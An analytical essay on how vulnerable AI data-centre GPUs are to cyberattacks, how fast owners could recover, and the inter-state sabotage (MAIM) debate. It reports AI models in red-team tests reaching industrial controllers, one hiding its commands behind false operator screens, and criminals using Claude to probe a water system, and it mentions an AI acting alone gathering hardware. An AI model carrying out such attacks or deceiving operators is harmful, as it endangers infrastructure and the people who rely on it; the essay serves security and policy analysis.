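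Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested AI models as attackers on real equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices that included industrial controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models met all eight of the firm's attack objectives. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network into the zone with the controllers in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

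One model identified a way to send commands to the controllers while making the operators' screens show something else, as Stuxnet had done at Natanz. Stuxnet's creators needed years and intimate knowledge of the plant, whereas the models in Virginia were given only the boundaries of the network. This comparison slightly overstates the models' ability, because they mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands, and the laboratory contained ordinary products with public manuals. Booz Allen, which sells security services, ran and reported the test itself.

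The models did not break anything, and the rules required them to stop for human approval before any physical action. Two of the obstacles they met are relevant to hardware damage. A controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a setting on the equipment itself prevented a remote motor start. The models often found ways around obstacles, but Help Net Security doesn't say whether they got around that setting.

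Planning an attack seems to be easier for the models than carrying it out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes 16,980 tests that Frenos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, ran on ten models. The three best models produced workable plans against simulated water and power systems in about 90 per cent of attempts. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did so in 36.2 per cent. Frenos noted that the plans sometimes left out essential steps or relied on access that the models did not have.

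In one real example, attackers in Mexico used Claude to search the networks of government organisations, and it identified a water system's management interface as a possible route to the controls. There is no evidence that the attackers reached those controls.

### GovAI's report on worms

A worm is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines how much more economic damage worms would do if AI helped people write them. Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

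They consider worms that erase, encrypt or corrupt data, like NotPetya and WannaCry. They argue that the hard part of making one is the "elite exploit", code that takes control of a computer remotely with high privileges, needs no action from the victim, and works on more than ten million systems. Their best evidence is that both worms used exploits belonging to the US National Security Agency within two months of a group called the Shadow Brokers publishing them in April 2017.

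Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions of either could have caused around $100 billion. They asked a small group of security experts and skilled forecasters to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. The respondents assumed by default that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

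Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing ten billion dollars in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and the paper presents the figures as rough orders of magnitude. The survey also began in July 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, dates that Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative.

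These estimates don't include broken hardware, because the report covers damage to data and explicitly leaves out attacks that cause physical damage, such as Stuxnet. It also leaves out worms that rewrite themselves after release, which would be the natural way for an AI to adapt to many kinds of machine. A worm of the type the report describes would disable GPU servers along with everything else that ran the vulnerable software.

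The report's reasoning also suggests that AI would help less with physical attacks. Halstead and Righetti chose to focus on data-damaging worms partly because lack of a single skill holds most attackers back. They say attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of capabilities, so improving one of them makes less difference. Destroying GPUs is similar to attacking infrastructure because the attacker must understand electronics as well as software.

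### What a better attacker gains

AI reduces the cost of finding flaws and of adapting an attack to many different systems. The anonymous LessWrong commenter who argued against a "Stuxnet for GPUs" expected such an attack to need hundreds of exploits. That objection was strong in 2022, when people had to write each exploit, but it is weaker now that a model can spend two days on a hardened network for a few hundred dollars. An attacker can also run many copies at once, and they can coordinate more easily than a large team of people, who would have to be hired, paid and kept quiet.

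The strongest argument that AI-enabled attackers could change this is that they could repeatedly disable systems faster than the owners can restore them, making the effects permanent in practice. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument, while accepting that the effects of past cyberattacks were mostly temporary and reversible. It proposes comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Both lead authors work for companies that deal in AI security, so they have some interest in the threat looking large.

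A rough formula shows what the comparison implies. If attackers disable each working machine at an average rate a, and owners restore each disabled one at a rate b, the share out of action settles at

f = a/(a + b)

If each repair takes three days and attackers disable each working machine about once every 30 days, about 9 per cent of the machines are down at any moment. If attackers disable each working machine every three days, half are down. No hardware breaks in either case. But the attackers need a new way in whenever the owners close the old one, and a desperate owner could disconnect a GPU cluster from outside networks and keep training models on it.

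### What it does not gain

Software commands cannot override a hardwired limit, however skilled the attacker. But AI might find a limit that engineers wrongly thought was hardwired, or another way to cause the same damage.

AI also cannot make an attacker certain of the outcome without test hardware. In a simulated network, a model can retry after a failure, and the testers can restore the network afterwards. Each destructive test uses up a GPU, and one H100 costs as much as about 150 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on "Zero Energy". Simulating the board would be cheaper, but the simulation could only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the parts, and manufacturers keep much of that information private.

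A government can afford such tests, but an AI system acting on its own would have to obtain expensive hardware and get someone to set it up without attracting attention. Better AI therefore makes it possible for many more attackers to disable computing hardware on a large scale, but destroying it on that scale probably still requires a state with laboratories.

### Defenders have the same tools

Manufacturers can use AI to look for flaws in their own firmware. They have plenty of boards to test, as well as the source code and circuit diagrams that most attackers lack. Some AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview to a group of defensive partners under an initiative called Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026).

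Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about a similar policy, in which vetted defenders would get a model four months before everyone else. The median respondent expected it to reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months was long enough. The AMI flaw gives some support to that doubt. Four months after AMI released its fix, NetApp had not yet listed fixed versions for some of its products, and attackers had been using the flaw for weeks. AI could have found the flaw sooner and written the fix faster, but someone still has to take the servers out of service to install it.

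Hardwired limits take even longer to deploy because they come only with new servers, but they don't weaken as attackers' AI models improve.

Halstead and Righetti say that it is still uncertain how AI will affect the balance between attack and defence, and that the question needs more research. AISI's December result doesn't settle it, because the models attacked a network that nobody was defending at the time. A test with a capable AI on each side, on servers with real management controllers, would give much better evidence about the risk to GPUs.

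## How long would it take to recover from each kind of attack?

Owners who can't keep every attacker out can still reduce the harm by recovering quickly. Restarting a server takes minutes, but replacing a large share of the world's GPUs would take most of a year because factories would have to make new ones.

### Restarts and reinstalled software

Lin and colleagues assumed that each recovery would take about 20 minutes when they estimated the effect of their memory attack on a cloud server. Recovery takes much longer when an incident stops many machines at once, even if no hardware breaks.

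| What the owners had to do | Case | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the cooling and restart | CME's data centre, 2025 | More than 10 hours |
| Delete one file on each machine | CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 | Six days for 97 per cent of the machines, by the company's count |
| Reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs | Maersk after NotPetya, 2017 | Ten days, according to its chairman |
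| Restore wiped devices and the systems that depended on them | Stryker, 2026 | 29 days |
| Update or replace bricked modems | Viasat, 2022 | Five weeks to ship nearly 30,000 new ones |

The CrowdStrike repair took only a few minutes per machine, but computers that crash while starting can't download a fix, so somebody often had to repair them in person. An AI data centre would probably reinstall its software faster than Maersk did, because its servers are nearly identical and administrators can load the same software onto thousands of them through the management controllers. They couldn't do this if the attackers had disabled the controllers too.

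The owner also has to find out how the attackers got in, since a reinstalled server that still has the same weakness is easy to wipe again. A training job can then continue from the last saved copy of the model's weights, if the attackers didn't reach the backups.

### How a server can restore its own firmware

Bricking a server needn't cause a longer outage than wiping it if the server can repair its own firmware. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-193, describes mechanisms that protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that happen anyway, and restore a good version quickly and securely.

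In a typical design, a small security chip on the board starts first and holds back the main processors. It reads their firmware and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* lists this kind of check among the tools for detecting tampering. If the hash doesn't match the one the manufacturer signed, the chip overwrites the bad firmware with a good copy, stored in memory that the operating system can't write to, before it lets the processors start.

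Some computers can restore corrupted firmware without a separate security chip. *Signed Recovery*, which describes the open-source start-up firmware EDK II, explains that firmware can detect its own corruption and restore itself, so that an attack does not permanently disable the machine. But the recovery program is stored in flash memory, like the firmware it repairs. If an attacker erases that program too, the machine cannot repair itself, whereas an independent security chip would still work.

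AMI, whose firmware runs in many makers' servers, explains three grades based on the NIST guidelines. A "protected" machine resists unauthorised changes but may be unable to undo one. A "recoverable" machine can detect corruption and repair it. A "resilient" machine meets all the guidelines. A machine earns a grade only if every critical device in it meets that grade's requirements. AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* includes the firmware of management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and GPUs in this rule. That is a demanding standard for an AI server. If the motherboard can restore itself but the network card can't, the server may start and still be unreachable.

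There is no public count of how many AI servers are recoverable in this sense. In a 2018 demonstration, Eclypsium researchers erased a server's firmware through its management controller, which suggests that older machines may not be recoverable.

Even a well-designed recovery chip may not end the attack. Its protected copy of the firmware may be an old version that contains the flaw the attackers used. If so, they could keep corrupting the firmware until the owner installs an update.

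### Why bricked machines may have to wait

Suppose an attack bricks 10,000 servers that can't restore themselves, and each needs two hours of a technician's time. Fifty technicians working eight-hour days would repair 200 servers a day and finish in 50 days. The average server would be down for 25 days. Servers with working recovery chips could repair themselves at the same time, so 10,000 would take about as long as one.

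Hiring more technicians would help, but few IT staff know how to rewrite a firmware chip. Parts could also run out, because operators stock spares for ordinary failures. If two per cent of management controllers fail in a normal year and the operator stocks six months of spares, it has 100 spare modules for its 10,000 servers. The supplier probably has more, but other victims of the same attack will be ordering them too.

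The operator doesn't have to wait the full 50 days to resume work. Technicians can restore the most valuable machines first, and a training job can often run on fewer servers, though more slowly.

### How long would it take to replace destroyed GPUs?

An operator can replace a handful of burned-out GPUs with spares or buy new ones. If an attack destroyed GPUs worldwide, every victim would want the same new chips, and recovery time would depend on how fast factories could make them.

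Let S be the world's stock of AI computing power just before the attack, and suppose it doubles every T months. Without an attack, the stock after t months would be S × 2^(t/T). The factories therefore add

S × (2^(t/T) − 1)

in that time. If the attack destroys a share f of the stock and production stays on trend, the stock is back at its old level once the new chips make up for the loss, which happens when 2^(t/T) − 1 = f. Solving for t gives

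t = T × log₂(1 + f)

If the attack destroys everything, f is 1 and recovery takes exactly one doubling time, because with steady growth the industry adds as much computing power in each doubling time as it had accumulated in its whole history before.

The latest figure for T is nine months, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* published on 29 October 2026. Epoch AI had earlier found that total capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, doubling every seven months, and that growth for NVIDIA's chips alone was about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every ten months.

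| Share of the stock destroyed | Months to recover, T = 7 | Months to recover, T = 9 | Months to recover, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| 100% | 7 | 9 | 10 |

The nine-month figure describes growth in sales, not in the stock. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at a steady rate, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate, but it has recently grown faster, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. If sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, the industry could replace everything that existed at the end of 2025 in about 8.4 months, so the formula with T = 9 slightly overestimates the recovery time.

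These times are short. For the imagined attack that destroyed 4.5 per cent of the world's stock, or 675,000 H100 equivalents, the formula gives a recovery time of about 17 days. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped two million H100 equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom alone could match the loss in about a month.

### What the formula leaves out

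The biggest assumption is that the factories keep working. If only a share q of planned production survives, the recovery time becomes T × log₂(1 + f/q). With T = 9 and a tenth of production left, regaining half the stock takes 23 months instead of five, and regaining all of it takes 31. Malware that burned out GPUs in data centres would not by itself harm the factories, but attackers could target them separately. Software has stopped chip factories before. In August 2018 a variant of the WannaCry worm disrupted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, which took about three days to recover.

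Production might also have to pause even if no factory were damaged. If the attackers had exploited a flaw in a board's design, new boards of the same design would have the same flaw, and buyers might refuse them until the manufacturer had fixed it. Each month without production would add a month to the recovery. But malware would leave the buildings, their power supply and most of their cooling intact, so operators could install new GPUs sooner than after a bombing or a fire.

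The formula also ignores that some new chips only replace ones that owners retire. This makes little difference for now because few chips are old enough to retire, and after an attack owners would keep old ones running longer.

Unequal losses matter more. A company that owned a tenth of the world's computing power and lost all of it would regain its old level in a little over five weeks if it could buy every new AI chip in the world, or in nine months if it could buy only its usual tenth. A rich company would probably outbid others and recover in a time somewhere between the two. Countries also differ in how many chips they can buy. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. American export controls limit what China can buy, so China could need much longer than the United States to replace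 the same share of its chips.

Finally, regaining the old level is not the same as catching up. The victims would have had more chips by then if the attack had never happened, and the destroyed chips remain missing from the total. With T = 9, the delay compared with the original trend shrinks as follows:

| Share destroyed | Right after the attack | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
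|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months behind | 2.9 months | 1.1 months | 0.4 months |
| 90% | 30 months behind | 5.7 months | 2.0 months | 0.8 months |

The gap shrinks because the lost chips become a smaller share of a growing stock. An attack that destroys existing GPUs therefore does the most harm to a project that needs them soon.

### Sabotage between states

How much a government gains by delaying a rival's AI depends on what it fears from that AI. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Either risk would give rivals good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Any state thinking of racing ahead would expect sabotage, and so might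 not try.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attacker could expect a devastating nuclear reply. A government could begin with spying and hidden sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and fire missiles only if those failed. The researchers think missiles would probably be unnecessary, and want states to develop better cyberattacks to avoid having to use missiles. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by burying it. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and intruders could still get in through its networks or staff.

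*Superintelligence Strategy* says Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. But its chapter on deterrence doesn't estimate how long a sabotaged project would take to recover.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that comparing AI sabotage with nuclear weapons is misleading. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and retaliation is almost certain to cause terrible damage. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual, so a rival may not know when to act, and it may not be able to see inside a secret project. Sabotage might also fail to stop the work, since the victim can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training elsewhere. They add that the saboteur takes an enormous risk. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear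 weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that this criticism judges MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM works by threatening to stop a project before it becomes dangerous, rather than by threatening retaliation as nuclear deterrence does. The saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. They also deny that a threat needs an exact red line, though they propose drawing one at AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. They expect such research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, long enough for rivals to react.

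This answers the nuclear comparison fairly well. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a harder objection. They argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well continue and hope for the best. A short recovery time strengthens this objection, because a state loses much less from sabotage if it can restart the project in a few weeks than it would by shutting the project down.

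Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might avoid the most dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They hope to hold back a superintelligence for some years, until states can verify each other's activities. This aim is more modest than preventing one indefinitely, and so easier to defend, but it still depends on sabotage causing a long enough delay to matter.

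Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the debate and estimates probabilities for the example of an American project and a Chinese saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a superintelligent America to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent.

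Delaney makes clear that these are his own judgments, but his six-month threshold can be compared with the replacement formula. With T = 9, an attack would have to destroy about 59 per cent of the stock for it to take six months to return to its old level. Delaney doesn't claim that malware could do this. His list of possible methods runs from cyberattacks to assassinations, missiles and nuclear explosions, and he thinks China would be much less likely to use the more extreme ones.

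### A model of physical strikes

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how far destroying computing hardware would set back American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It compares the normal growth of each country's computing power with its growth after an attack, and allows for better algorithms, which let developers do more with the chips they have. The model starts from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected that the world's stock of computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until December 2027. This is a little slower than the growth in Epoch AI's recent figures, so the model may slightly overstate how long the losses would last.

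A single strike on installed chips had very little effect on the overall timeline, even when it destroyed 90 per cent of a country's computing power, because the country soon brought large numbers of new chips into use. Attacking the chip factories caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack came early, before the victim had most of the hardware it needed. Attacking both the installed chips and the factories kept the strikes effective for longer. The most effective campaign also destroyed 90 per cent of the new computing power that came into use each month.

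The victim could recover much of the lost time by taking chips from other uses. Giving nine-tenths of the country's surviving computing power to its leading AI company almost cancelled the effect of a combined strike on data centres and factories. After some attacks on factories alone, the leading company ended up with more computing power for research than it would have had in peacetime.

The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, no attack in the model caused a delay of more than three years. The model includes only damage to computing hardware, so killing researchers or wrecking the wider economy might cause a longer delay. It also assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned rate, although private investors might not want to pay for data centres that a foreign government keeps destroying.

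The model assumes that hardware has been destroyed and calculates the consequences, without testing whether malware could destroy it. Malware that burned out GPUs but left the factories intact would resemble the model's single strike on installed chips, which was the least effective kind of attack. Even a cyberweapon that destroyed nine out of ten GPUs might therefore do little to stop a determined state with access to new chips.

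### Could repeated disabling cause as long a delay?

Suppose an attack destroys half the stock of machines at the start of a year. If the stock would otherwise have doubled every nine months, the owners lose about 30 per cent of the computing they would have done that year. Attackers could cause the same loss without breaking anything by disabling every machine for a total of about 111 days. The faster the owners restore the machines, the more attacks this would take.

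| Average repair time | Attacks needed in a year, if each disables every machine |
|---|---|
| One hour, with automatic recovery | About 2,700 |
| Three days, after a wiper | 37 |
| 25 days, if technicians rewrite the firmware | 4 or 5 |

Repeated disabling could delay a project as much in a year as one act of destruction, but only if repairs are slow or the attackers keep finding ways back in. If servers restore their own firmware automatically, the number of attacks needed to cause that delay rises from a handful over the year to several a day. Automatic recovery is therefore valuable even to an owner who is fairly sure that nobody can burn out its GPUs.

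Real attackers would achieve less than the table suggests, because the owner would close each way in after discovering it and would probably disconnect its most important machines after a few attacks. A government that attacked a nuclear-armed rival 37 times in a year would also risk retaliation each time. Repeated disabling might still be more useful in negotiations than destruction, because the attacker could stop and the owner would still have the computers if the two sides reached an agreement.

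A hidden attack could cause a long delay without disabling any machines. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that hackers could quietly interfere with training so that the finished model performs badly. Training runs are hard to predict, so the developer might blame bad luck or its own mistakes. If it discovered the sabotage at the end of a four-month run, it could have to start again and lose four months of work.
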